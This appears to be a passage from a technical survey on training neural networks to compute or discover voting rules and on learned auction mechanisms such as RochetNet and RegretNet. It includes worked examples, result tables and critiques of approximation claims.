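In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained networks whose output cannot depend on the order of the ballots, so every rule they compute is anonymous. In DeepSets, the simplest of their three architectures, an encoder network turns each ballot into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every voter. DeepSets then adds up these lists, and a decoder network turns the total into one score per alternative. The alternative with the highest score wins. The other two architectures, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the Set Transformer, also let the network compare ballots before it combines them.

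DeepSets, the Set Transformer and GIN are all universal approximators of anonymous rules. Anil and Bao cite earlier proofs for the first two and add their own for GIN. With three alternatives, for example, there are six possible rankings. The DeepSets encoder can give each ranking its own entry, so that the sum over all ballots counts how many voters cast each ranking. Two ballots abc (a over b over c) and one ballot bca give (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). An anonymous rule can depend only on these counts, and a large enough decoder can act as a lookup table that assigns a winner to each list of counts. In the proof for GIN, different collections of ballots likewise lead to different internal results, and further layers can then assign any winner to each. Like the older theorems, these results do not limit how large the network may need to be. With 29 alternatives there are about 9 × 10³⁰ rankings,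 far too many to give each an entry.

Anil and Bao trained networks with about 10 million weights on some 20 million random elections, with up to 99 voters and 29 alternatives. They also trained an ordinary network of the same size for three times as long. The table gives the share of new elections in which each network picked the right winner. The Maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is best. The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible and elects its top alternative. (For Kemeny, the elections had at most 10 alternatives.)

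| Rule | Set Transformer | GIN | DeepSets | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borda | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Copeland | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Kemeny | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On real preference data, such as a survey about sushi, every network was right at least 96% of the time, probably because such elections are close less often.

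Leaving aside the normalization steps between layers, a DeepSets network smaller than Anil and Bao's can compute Copeland exactly, so a lack of neurons does not explain the low scores for that rule. Twenty-nine alternatives form 406 pairs. For each pair, two ReLU neurons in the encoder can compute which alternative a voter ranks higher, and summing over voters gives the majority margin. Two neurons in the decoder turn the margin into 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the output layer adds up each alternative's results. This takes 812 neurons in each of two hidden layers, while Anil and Bao's layers have 1,065. Training on 20 million elections did not find weights that compute the rule.

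With less data, a network can learn a different rule from the one in its examples. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, trained ordinary networks on 100 to 3,000 elections with up to 11 voters and 5 alternatives. On limited samples, the networks' choices were closest to Borda whichever rule supplied the examples. In one case that Hornischer and Terzopoulou report, with 7 voters and 3 alternatives, a network trained on Plurality agreed with Borda in 95% of elections and with Plurality in 86%. The encoding probably contributed, because Burka and colleagues describe each ballot by its pairwise comparisons. An alternative's Borda score on a ballot is the number of alternatives ranked below it, which is a sum of these comparisons, whereas Plurality gives it a point only if it wins all of them.

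Burka and colleagues also write that, because networks are universal approximators, a network will learn any voting rule from a large enough sample. This claim goes beyond what the approximation theorems prove, as does Hornik's remark about learning machines.

### Networks that also treat the alternatives alike

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) uses a graph neural network that is both anonymous (it treats all voters alike) and neutral (it treats all alternatives alike). The graph has a node for each voter and each alternative. A link joins every voter to every alternative and carries a number for the alternative's place on that voter's ballot. In each round, every node updates its state by combining its neighbours' states with the numbers on its links. After four rounds, each alternative's node produces a score. The nodes have no names, and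 the same weights work for any number of voters and alternatives.

Li and colleagues claim to prove that this network is a universal approximator of voting rules. The claim is false, as these eight ballots show:

abcd, bcda, cdab, dabc, acbd, cbda, bdac, dacb.

Every alternative is in each of the four places exactly twice. All alternatives' nodes start in the same state, and so do all voters' nodes. In each round, all alternatives receive the same collection of messages, and so do all voters, so the nodes of each kind remain identical. The network therefore gives all four alternatives the same score, whatever its weights and number of rounds. But Copeland elects only a, which beats b and c by 5 votes to 3 and loses to d, for 2 points. Alternatives b and c draw with each other and beat d, for 1.5 points each, and d has 1 point.

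The mistake is in a lemma which states that two elections must be the same up to renaming if this kind of network cannot distinguish them. Such a network cannot distinguish the eight ballots from two copies of abcd, bcda, cdab, dabc, where the four alternatives really are interchangeable.

This hardly affects average accuracy. In a random election with many voters, the alternatives usually differ in how often voters rank them in each place. The first round then distinguishes the alternatives, the second lets each voter's node record that voter's whole ballot, and the third can collect all the ballots.

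Li and colleagues trained a network on elections with up to 50 voters and 10 alternatives and tested it on elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives. It picked the right winner in every election under Borda, but in only 78% under Copeland and 49% under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. For the last two rules, a network with a million weights did no better than one with 100,000. Density is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on a given rule. Li and colleagues' network is not dense even among the anonymous and neutral rules, yet it picked every Borda winner in this test. Anil and Bao's networks are dense among the anonymous rules but still get Copeland wrong in almost one election in five.

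### Which families of rules examples can teach

Someone who knows that the target rule belongs to a particular family may need far fewer examples to learn it. Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues study this in *The learnability of voting rules* (2009), using the standard PAC (probably approximately correct) model of learning. The learner sees random elections with their winners and must, with high probability, return a rule that is wrong on at most a small share of elections from the same distribution. A family is efficiently learnable if the number of examples and the computing time grow only polynomially.

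Scoring rules are efficiently learnable. With three alternatives, such a rule gives $\alpha_1$ points for a first place, $\alpha_2$ for a second and $\alpha_3$ for a third. Suppose that a wins when two voters cast abc and one casts bca. Then a's score is at least b's:

$$2\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 \ge \alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_2 \le \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_3}{2}.$$

Each example gives linear inequalities like this one, and linear programming finds points that satisfy them all. For 55 voters and 5 alternatives, the bound that Procaccia and colleagues use implies that about 27,000 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence.

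Voting trees, which work like knock-out tournaments, are harder to learn. The majority winner of each contest moves up, and an alternative may enter at several places. With $2k + 2$ alternatives, learning a voting tree takes a number of examples proportional to $2^k$ because the family of possible trees is so rich. For 42 alternatives, even an error of 1/8 requires more than half a million examples. If the number of entry places grows only polynomially with the number of alternatives, a polynomial number of examples is enough, although finding a tree that fits them can still be NP-hard.

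These results assume that the target rule belongs to the family, but Procaccia and colleagues also consider the case where it can be any voting rule. For a family whose size is exponential in the numbers of voters and alternatives, they prove that in large elections almost every voting rule disagrees with every member of the family on at least nearly half of all profiles. Networks form such a family if their total number of bits grows only polynomially with the size of the election, so the theorem leads to a similar conclusion to the earlier count for 55 voters.

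### Five axioms and Arrow's limit

A search without examples needs some other standard for a good rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou use five axioms:

- **Anonymity:** reordering the voters does not change the winners.
- **Neutrality:** renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way.
- **Condorcet principle:** an alternative that beats every other in a majority contest (a Condorcet winner) is the only winner.
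- **Pareto principle:** if every voter ranks x above y, then y does not win.
- **Independence:** if x wins and y loses, then y also loses in every other profile where the same voters rank x above y.

Plurality violates independence at the profile abc, abc, bca, where a wins and b loses. If the second voter moves c to the top, every voter still ranks a and b in the same order, but all three alternatives now tie, so b is among the winners.

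Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem limits what any such search can find. In the version Hornischer and Terzopoulou use, no voting rule for three or more alternatives satisfies anonymity, Pareto and independence at every profile. If we also require neutrality, an example with three voters is enough to show why.

No rule can satisfy anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and independence together. With the ballots abc, cab and bca, replacing a with b, b with c and c with a only reorders the ballots, so an anonymous and neutral rule must elect all three alternatives. The same holds for acb, bac and cba. With the ballots abc, abc and bca, every voter ranks b above c, so c loses by Pareto. If a won, independence would require c to lose under acb, bac and cba too, because in both cases the first two voters rank a above c and the third ranks c above a. But c wins there, so a must lose and b is the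 only winner. The first two voters rank a above b and the third ranks b above a, as in abc, cab and bca, so independence would require a to lose there too, but a wins.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore measure how often a rule satisfies each axiom. They draw 400 random profiles to which the axiom applies and count those where they find no violation. For anonymity and neutrality, they try 50 reorderings or renamings of each profile. For independence, they try 256 altered profiles for each pair of a winner and a loser.

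### Accurate imitations that break axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran three experiments with three architectures. The first is an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the second is a convolutional network, which processes the profile like an image. The third averages the lists of numbers that encode the ballots, which makes it anonymous by design. Hornischer and Terzopoulou call it a word embedding classifier, but "ballot-averaging network" is more descriptive.

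In the first experiment, each architecture was trained to imitate Plurality, Borda and Copeland on elections with up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives. The networks had between 500,000 and 1.8 million weights and were trained on three million elections. They were fairly accurate, and like the rules they imitated, they never violated Pareto. But all of them often violated neutrality, and the two architectures that are not anonymous by design often violated anonymity too. The ballot-averaging network trained on Plurality chose the wrong winners in 4.6% of profiles and violated neutrality in 19.5%, although Plurality is neutral.

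Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that the networks reproduce the outcomes of a rule without following its principles. The gap between the accuracy and neutrality results is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the neutrality test is much stricter. A network passes only if its choices are consistent across a profile and 50 renamed versions of it. If it made mistakes independently in 4.6% of cases, it would make at least one in about 91% of such groups of 51. A violation rate of 19.5% therefore suggests that the mistakes are concentrated in certain elections, perhaps the close ones. Hornischer and Terzopoulou mention in a footnote that the stricter test makes the result less surprising. The violations still matter to anyone who wants to use the network, because the alternatives' names could affect the result in nearly a fifth of elections.

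The second experiment tested whether extra examples can teach the axioms. Hornischer and Terzopoulou added copies of elections with known winners, renaming the alternatives or reordering the voters. Training on these copies did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity compared with training on the same number of new elections, and in several cases neutrality got worse. The copies did reduce the number of new elections needed: when only 10% of the training elections were new and the rest were renamed copies, accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of the accuracy with all new elections.

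### Turning an axiom into a training signal

In the third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou gave the networks no winners to imitate and trained them only to satisfy axioms, using random elections with up to 55 voters and 5 alternatives.

Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of violations directly. A small change in the weights usually changes no winner, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. Each axiom therefore needs a loss function that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. For Pareto, this is

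$$L_P = \sum_{(x,y)\,:\,\text{all voters rank } x \text{ above } y} p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the network's output for alternative y after the sigmoid, and y wins if $p_y$ is above 0.5.

Suppose the ballots are abc, abc, bac and the outputs are 0.6 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.7 for c, so that all three win. Every voter ranks both a and b above c, so c is the lower-ranked alternative in two pairs. The loss is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and a step of gradient descent changes the weights to lower $p_c$. Once $p_c$ is below 0.5, c no longer wins and the network satisfies the axiom at this profile. The loss is still positive, so training continues to push $p_c$ towards 0.

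On its own, this loss would reward a network that never elects anyone, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou add another term, $\max(0.5 - p_{\max},\, 0)$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest output. This term is 0.2 for outputs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0 whenever some alternative wins. The Condorcet loss compares the outputs with a list that has a 1 for the Condorcet winner and a 0 for every other alternative. The ballot-averaging network did best when trained on just these three terms, without the loss for independence.

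The network still has to be neutral, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou achieve this after training by *neutrality averaging*. Suppose two of three voters prefer a to b, and the raw scores before the sigmoid are 0.4 for a and −0.3 for b. An alternative wins if its score is positive, so only a wins. The procedure works as follows.

1. Swap the names a and b on every ballot and run the network again. Suppose it now gives a 0.1 and b 0.2, so both win. This violates neutrality, which requires b to win alone.
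2. Swap the names back in the result, which gives a 0.2 and b 0.1.
3. Average the two sets of scores. This gives 0.3 for a and −0.1 for b, so a wins alone.

If the election had started with the names swapped, the same two runs would have given 0.3 to b and −0.1 to a. The averaged rule is therefore neutral. With five alternatives, the network runs 120 times, once for each way to assign the names.

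### The rule that the search found

The table gives the percentage of profiles at which each rule satisfied each axiom, when all profiles are equally likely for a given number of voters and alternatives. Stable Voting, a recent rule based on majority margins, had the highest average of the 16 known rules compared.

| Rule | Average | Condorcet | Independence | Anonymity | Neutrality | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
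| Plurality | 81.8 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Borda | 86.5 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copeland | 85.6 | 100 | 28.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Voting | 88.6 | 100 | 43.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary network, neutrality-averaged | 85.3 | 95.0 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Ballot-averaging network, plain | 81.7 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 100 | 72.5 | 100 |
| Ballot-averaging network, neutrality-averaged | 87.6 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

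The best network's average of 87.6 is well above Plurality's and one point below Stable Voting's. With 400 profiles per axiom, a one-point difference could be due to chance. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five rounds of testing, the network was slightly ahead, 88.5 to 88.1. It also beat the closest known rules when they sampled voters and alternatives as points in a plane, but not under two other distributions of preferences.

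All the known rules score 100 on anonymity, neutrality and Pareto, so they differ only on the Condorcet principle and independence. Elections with only two alternatives inflate the independence scores, because the voters' preferences between the two determine the whole profile and independence holds automatically. The number of alternatives in each test election is random, and nearly a quarter of the elections to which the axiom applies have only two. For elections with three or more, the scores in the table correspond to roughly 23% for the best network, 25% for Stable Voting and 6% for Plurality.

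The network's score for independence was a side effect, because its loss did not include that axiom. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest that the architecture has an inductive bias towards independence. Longer training weakened the effect. In a separate run, the network started at 97.5% on Condorcet and 46% on independence. After another 20,000 steps, Condorcet had risen to 100% and independence had fallen to 38.5%. After 40,000 more, independence was 31.8%, even though the loss included it for the last 20,000 of those steps. The average fell from 88.7 to 86.3. The quality of the rule therefore depends partly on when training stops.

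Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that the new rule chooses different winners from each known rule in at least 9.3% of profiles, though their table gives 9.0% for the closest, Black's rule. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winners otherwise. The five known rules closest to the new rule differ from one another in 4% to 14% of profiles, so by this measure the new rule is as distinct from them as they are from one another.

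Many of the differences are small. The network and Stable Voting choose different sets of winners in 9.5% of profiles. In 4.9% of profiles, the network elects all of Stable Voting's winners and at least one other alternative, and in 2.2% it elects only some of Stable Voting's winners. In the remaining 2.4%, each elects an alternative that the other does not. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with eight voters in which the network elects a, while Borda, Copeland, Black's rule and Stable Voting all elect b. The network's outputs are 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, the Borda scores are 20 for a and 21 for b, and the majority contest between them is a tie. The choice of a is defensible, but slightly different weights could have reversed it.

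Other researchers have judged voting rules by voters' welfare. Anil and Bao trained networks to pick the alternative with the highest total utility from voters' rankings alone, and the networks did so more often than Plurality, Borda, Copeland or Maximin. Li and colleagues trained their voting network against a second network that casts insincere ballots for about a fifth of the voters. This protected welfare when the manipulators knew only their own preferences, but manipulators who knew how the election would turn out if everyone voted sincerely could still exploit a voting network after its training had ended.

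### What averaging the ballots preserves

The ballot-averaging step may exclude some rules from the search. It discards the order of the voters, as intended, but it could also discard the number of voters, because duplicating every ballot leaves the average unchanged. In that case, the network could never compute a rule such as "all candidates tie unless at least ten people vote".

Padding prevents this because the network always averages 55 lists, using a special padding list $\mathbf{p}$ to fill the empty places when there are fewer voters. One voter with the list $\mathbf{v}$ gives $(\mathbf{v} + 54\mathbf{p})/55$, and two such voters give $(2\mathbf{v} + 53\mathbf{p})/55$. These averages differ whenever $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ differ.

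Each list has only 100 numbers, but that is enough to record how many voters cast each of the 120 rankings of five alternatives, because one number can hold two counts. For example, the first entry can be 1 for one ranking, 56 for another and 0 for all the rest. If the voters' first entries add up to 175, then 7 voters cast the first ranking and 3 cast the second, since 175 = 7 + 3 × 56 and no count exceeds 55. Sixty entries can store all 120 counts in this way, and another 17 are enough for the 33 rankings of fewer alternatives. With suitable lists, the average therefore preserves everything that an anonymous rule may use.

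Neutrality averaging does not exclude any neutral rule either, because if the raw scores have the right sign for every naming of the alternatives, their average does too.

In practice, the lists come from Word2vec, an algorithm that gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Its design does not ensure that different profiles have clearly different averages. The larger restriction comes after the averaging, where two hidden layers of 128 neurons have to turn the average into winners.

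### Does the search cover the space of rules?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou infer from the approximation theorems that networks are dense among all voting rules, and that a search with them can therefore explore every area of the space. The first claim is true of networks of unlimited size. Because the space is finite, a lookup table is enough to show this, and the theorems of Cybenko and Hornik aren't needed.

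The second half does not follow for the networks in the experiment. The ballot-averaging network can represent only a tiny fraction of the anonymous rules, as the earlier count for 55 voters showed. Training may also fail to find a rule that a network can represent, as it did with Copeland despite millions of labelled examples.

"Areas" could also mean something weaker. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe Arrow's theorem as dividing the space of rules into areas, such as the rules that satisfy both anonymity and Pareto. A search explores an area in this sense if it finds at least one rule there. Small networks can do this wherever a simple rule satisfies the axioms, as Borda satisfies anonymity and Pareto. This version of the claim is plausible, but it depends on simple rules existing in the area, not on density.

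Their best reply is that the search, without being given any examples of winners, found a rule that differs from the known ones and scores about as well as the best of them. This success does not depend on a universal approximation theorem. It shows that the search can find at least one good rule that people had not written down.

The new rule is much weaker evidence of coverage because it is close to the old ones. It agrees with each of its five nearest neighbours in 88% to 91% of profiles, whereas a random rule for five alternatives would agree with them in about 3%. The Condorcet loss explains much of this agreement. When a large, odd number of voters rank the alternatives at random, there is a Condorcet winner in about 91% of elections with three alternatives and 75% with five, and every rule that satisfies the Condorcet principle chooses that winner.

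Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest that the known rules may already be close to the best possible. Another explanation is that training favoured simple rules, or rules similar to Borda, and missed better ones that are less like these. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but the following tests could.

A researcher could test whether training finds an unusual rule without examples of winners. The researcher would choose the rule in advance, check by ordinary imitation that the network can represent it, and then train the network on a loss that the rule minimizes. Anil and Bao came close to such a test. Their networks picked the best alternative at least as often as the rule that maximizes expected total utility, which is a known scoring rule. But scoring rules are also the easiest for networks to learn, so the chosen rule should be of another kind, such as one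 that depends on majority contests or on the number of voters.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a result by Robert Powers that, with three voters and three alternatives, an anonymous rule satisfies independence at least 1.3% and at most 25.5% of the time. A search that uses Powers's way of counting should therefore reach 25.5%. This case has only 56 anonymous profiles, while 55 voters and five alternatives give roughly 10⁴⁶. If the search stops well short of 25.5% in the small case, we have little reason to trust it in the large one.

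Hornischer and Terzopoulou report their main results for one random seed. Repeating the search with hundreds of seeds, several widths and different scales of initial weights would show how much the resulting rules vary. If new runs keep finding rules that earlier runs missed, the search has not yet found all the rules it can reach. If all runs end near the same rule, planted rules could help show whether it is the best one or only the one that the network's bias favours.

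## Auction rules: searching among rules that must satisfy a constraint

A voting network may still be useful if it breaks an axiom on a few profiles, but if an auction breaks its main constraint, bidders can exploit the flaw, and the revenue it seemed to earn may disappear. Some researchers therefore build the constraint into the network, as in voting networks designed to treat all voters alike. Others penalize violations during training. Auctions are a good test of both approaches because the best possible revenue is known in some cases.

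### Auctions and incentive compatibility

An auction is a rule that takes bids and returns an allocation and payments. With two bidders and two items, each bidder states a value for each item, so the input is four numbers. The output is the probability that each bidder gets each item, plus a payment for each bidder. In the examples below, a bidder values the two items together at the sum of their separate values, and each separate value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, unless stated otherwise. A bidder's utility is the value of what they receive minus their payment.

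An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by misreporting their values, whatever the others bid. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the auction is not incentive compatible. A bidder with a value of 0.8 whose rival bids 0.5 earns nothing by bidding 0.8, but 0.29 by bidding 0.51. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, this bidder pays 0.5 with either bid and has no reason to misreport. An auction should also never leave a truthful bidder worse off than staying away. We call an auction that meets both conditions *compliant*. The goal is to find the compliant auction with the highest expected revenue.

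Roger Myerson solved this problem for a single item in 1981. For several items and several bidders, *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) reports only one known exact solution, Andrew Yao's from 2017, which covers two items whose values can each take only two levels. Nobody knows the optimal auction for two bidders and two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

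### Close to compliant is not compliant

Suppose one bidder can buy one item at a fixed price of 0.5. This auction is compliant and earns 0.25 on average, the most any compliant auction can earn in this setting. If the auction instead charges $0.5 + \delta(b - 0.5)$ for a bid $b$ of at least 0.5, with a small $\delta > 0$, payments change by at most $\delta/2$, which can be as small as we like. But a bidder who values the item at more than 0.5 now gains by bidding exactly 0.5. So although unconstrained density provides networks close to every compliant auction, those networks need not be compliant.

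How much bidders can gain by misreporting their values depends on how the error is measured. If a network's allocation probability and payment are both within $\epsilon$ of the compliant auction's at every bid, a bidder's utility from any bid changes by at most $2\epsilon$, so no misreport gains more than $4\epsilon$. A small average error doesn't guarantee a small gain. Suppose the network charges 0.5 as before but gives the item away for free for bids between 0.7 and 0.7001. The average error in the payment is 0.00005, but if bidders know this, they will all bid in that range, and revenue will drop from 0.25 to 0.

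### RochetNet: a menu for one bidder

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced three auction networks: RochetNet for a single bidder, MyersonNet for a single item, and the more general RegretNet. RochetNet always satisfies the constraint. It offers the bidder a menu on which each option has a price and a probability of receiving each item.

For example, a menu might offer either item alone for 0.667 and both for 0.862. The bidder can also take nothing and pay nothing. The table gives the utility of each purchase for four bidders.

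| Values | Item 1 | Item 2 | Both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.233 | −0.567 | 0.138 | item 1 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | −0.567 | 0.133 | 0.038 | item 2 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | −0.067 | −0.167 | 0.238 | both |
| (0.4, 0.4) | −0.267 | −0.267 | −0.062 | nothing |

About 13.0% of bidders buy a single item for 0.667 and 53.6% buy both for 0.862, so the expected revenue is about 0.549. These prices give the optimal auction, which Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found in 2006. Selling the items separately at 0.5 each earns 0.5, and selling only the pair, at the best price of 0.816, earns 0.544.

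The bidder's utility under this menu is

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \max\{0,\; v_1 - 0.667,\; v_2 - 0.667,\; v_1 + v_2 - 0.862\}.$$

RochetNet has the same form, a maximum of linear functions and 0. The coefficients are allocation probabilities, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1, and the constants are negated prices. Gradient descent adjusts both to raise revenue. The auction satisfies the constraint for every setting of the weights, because the menu does not depend on the bid and the auction picks the option that is best for a bidder with the stated values. A false bid therefore can't get the bidder a better option than a truthful one would.

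This form is also general enough. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a utility function comes from an incentive-compatible auction exactly when it is convex, never decreases, and has slopes of at most 1. The slopes are the allocation probabilities. For example, when the bidder's values are (0.6, 0.5), the utility is $v_1 + v_2 - 0.862$, which has slope 1 in both values, so the bidder gets both items. The payment is the value received minus the utility, 1.1 − 0.238 = 0.862.

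Every convex function is a maximum of linear functions, possibly infinitely many. For two items, we can approximate it with a finite menu by rounding every allocation probability to the nearest multiple of 0.01 and keeping the prices. Each option's utility changes by at most 0.005 per item, so the bidder's best utility changes by at most 0.01. Only 101 × 101 = 10,201 different allocations remain, and the menu needs only the cheapest option for each. *Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (Nehzati, 2025) proves a general version that also covers bidders whose values are not sums over items.

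Revenue depends on the slopes of the utility function as well as its values, and two functions with similar values can have very different slopes, as the earlier example of a fast, shallow wave showed. Convexity prevents this, because the slope of a convex function $f$ at $x$ lies between

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x-t)}{t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f(x+t) - f(x)}{t}$$

for every $t > 0$. If another convex function is within $\epsilon$ of $f$, its own limits differ from these by at most $2\epsilon/t$. As the approximation improves, its slopes therefore converge to those of $f$ wherever $f$ has a slope.

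The allocations and payments converge in average error, but Nehzati's claim that the allocations converge uniformly is too strong. For a single item, prices of 0.50 and 0.51 give utilities within 0.01 of each other, but a bidder with a value of 0.505 buys only at the lower price. Convergence in average error is enough to show that the revenue of the best finite menu comes as close as desired to the optimum.

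Density again doesn't limit how large the menu must be. With ten items, rounding to multiples of 0.01 leaves about 10²⁰ possible allocations and guarantees the utility only to within 0.05. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that optimal auctions for several items can require exponentially complex menus. In the cases Dütting and colleagues tested, however, a menu of 1,000 options came within about 0.05% of the known optimum after less than ten minutes of training.

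Nehzati trained menus for up to 250 items. With 250 items, the menu earned 0.450 per item, compared with 0.25 from selling the items separately and an upper bound of 0.5. With six items, it earned 0.321 per item, and the optimum is 0.324. With twelve, it earned 0.353 per item, less than the 0.361 from the best known auction. A large enough menu can approximate that auction as closely as desired, so the gap comes from the menu's size or the training.

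### RegretNet: penalizing the gain from misreporting

RegretNet can handle several bidders and several items. It consists of two general networks, one for allocations and one for payments. The architecture ensures that the probabilities of allocating an item add up to at most 1. It also sets each payment to a fraction of the bidder's stated value for what they receive, so truthful bidders never pay more than that value. The architecture does not ensure incentive compatibility.

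Instead, training penalizes *regret*, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting, averaged over all the bidders' values. If $R_i$ is bidder $i$'s regret, training minimizes

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i R_i\Big)^2.$$

At regular intervals, the method raises $\lambda_i$ by $\rho R_i$, so the penalty on regret grows as long as regret persists. It estimates regret by using gradient ascent to search for each bidder's best false bid.

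Dütting and colleagues compared RochetNet and RegretNet with five optimal auctions for one bidder and two items. (They list the first optimum as 0.550, slightly above the exact value.)

| Bidder's values | Optimum | RochetNet | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| 4 to 16 and 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.779 | 9.734 |
| Spread over the triangle $v_1 + v_2 \le 1$ | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
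| Each between 0 and 1, wants only one item | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Each between 2 and 3, wants only one item | 2.137 | 2.136 | 2.137 |

RegretNet's measured regret was below 0.001 in all five cases. In the first and third, it earned 0.004 more than the optimum, which no auction that satisfies the constraint can do. The extra revenue is at least four times the measured regret.

A case with one bidder and one item shows how a small regret can allow a larger increase in revenue. The rule keeps the fixed price of 0.5 for bids of at least 0.5. A lower bid $b$ wins with probability $0.001/(0.5 - b)$, or 1 if that is smaller, and pays $b$ if it wins. A bid of 0.4, for example, wins 1% of the time. The bidder can gain at most 0.001 by misreporting, yet with truthful bids revenue rises from 0.25 to about 0.253. If the bidder instead chooses the most profitable misreport, they bid 0.499 when their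 value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and revenue falls to 0.2495.

For two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best compliant auction that Dütting and colleagues knew of. They thought RegretNet's tiny regret was very unlikely to explain the difference. They also trained auctions for up to five bidders and ten items. Linear programming, an older method, approximates the problem with a finite list of possible values. For two bidders and three items, with only five possible values per item, linear programming took 69 hours and had a regret of 0.019, while RegretNet took about nine hours.

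Gradient ascent may miss the best false bid, so the true regret can be higher than the measured regret. A mixed-integer program, which optimizes over both whole numbers and continuous quantities, can search more thoroughly. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses such programs to verify learned auctions. Verification took between 21 and 100 minutes for one set of ten auctions. All the RegretNet auctions whose results the paper reports passed, though it suggests that RegretNet may need far more training for three or more bidders.

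### Affine maximizers: compliant but not dense

An older family, the affine maximizer auctions, is always compliant for any number of bidders. Such an auction has a list of possible allocations $a_k$, a positive weight $w_i$ for each bidder and a boost $b_k$ for each allocation. It picks the allocation with the highest

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a_k) + b_k,$$

where $v_i(a_k)$ is bidder $i$'s stated value for what they receive under $a_k$. Each bidder then pays the amount by which their presence lowers the rest of this total, divided by their weight.

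For example, let two bidders compete for one item, with both weights 1, a boost of 0.5 for not selling and no other boosts. If the bids are 0.8 and 0.6, the first bidder wins. Without the first bidder, the highest total would be 0.6. When the first bidder wins, the total excluding their own bid is 0, so they pay the difference, 0.6. If the second bid is 0.3 instead, the best outcome without the first bidder is not to sell, so the first bidder pays 0.5. The boost therefore acts as a minimum price. Once the other bids are fixed, each bidder in effect faces a menu whose prices do not depend on their own bid, so the auction is compliant.

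Some compliant auctions are not affine maximizers. Suppose bidder 1 wins and pays $v_2^2$ if $v_1 > v_2^2$, and otherwise bidder 2 wins and pays $\sqrt{v_1}$. This auction is compliant because each bidder's price depends only on the other's bid. But the boundary between its two outcomes is curved, and in an affine maximizer the boundary between two allocations is always straight. Adding allocations, including lotteries, cannot reproduce this auction. The total the auction maximizes would have to be $w_1v_1$ plus a constant where bidder 1 wins and $w_2v_2$ plus a constant where bidder 2 wins, and these cannot be equal along a curve. Affine maximizers are therefore not dense among the compliant auctions.

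Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if bidders may attach any value to any outcome, including what others receive, every compliant rule is an affine maximizer. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, point out that this theorem does not apply to ordinary auctions, where bidders care only about their own items.

Curry and colleagues trained affine maximizers by gradient descent, and the resulting auctions earned revenue of up to 0.868 with two bidders and two items. Training started with up to 4,096 allocations, but the final auctions used only 7 to 10 of them. Retraining only those allocations from their original starting values gave an average revenue of 0.870, compared with 0.772 for equally few allocations with new random starting values. As with sparse parities, gradient descent can need a much larger model to find a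 rule than is needed to represent it.

*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) introduces AMenuNet, which uses a neural network to compute the allocations, weights and boosts. It acknowledges that methods like RegretNet generally earn more revenue.

### Density within a constraint: monotone networks

Restricting a network so that it always satisfies a constraint can also exclude some rules that satisfy the constraint. A proof that unrestricted networks can approximate any function doesn't show whether this happens, so we need a separate proof that the restricted networks can approximate every permitted rule as closely as we like.

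Suppose a rule's score must never decrease when an input rises. A ReLU network meets this condition if all its weights are non-negative (its biases may have any sign). But such a network is also convex, because adding convex, non-decreasing functions or applying a ReLU to one gives another such function. Take the target $\min(2x, 1)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, which never decreases but levels off at $x = 1/2$. A convex function's value at 1/2 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 1. If its error is at most $e$ everywhere, then

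$$1 - e \;\le\; \frac{e + (1 + e)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \ge \tfrac14.$$

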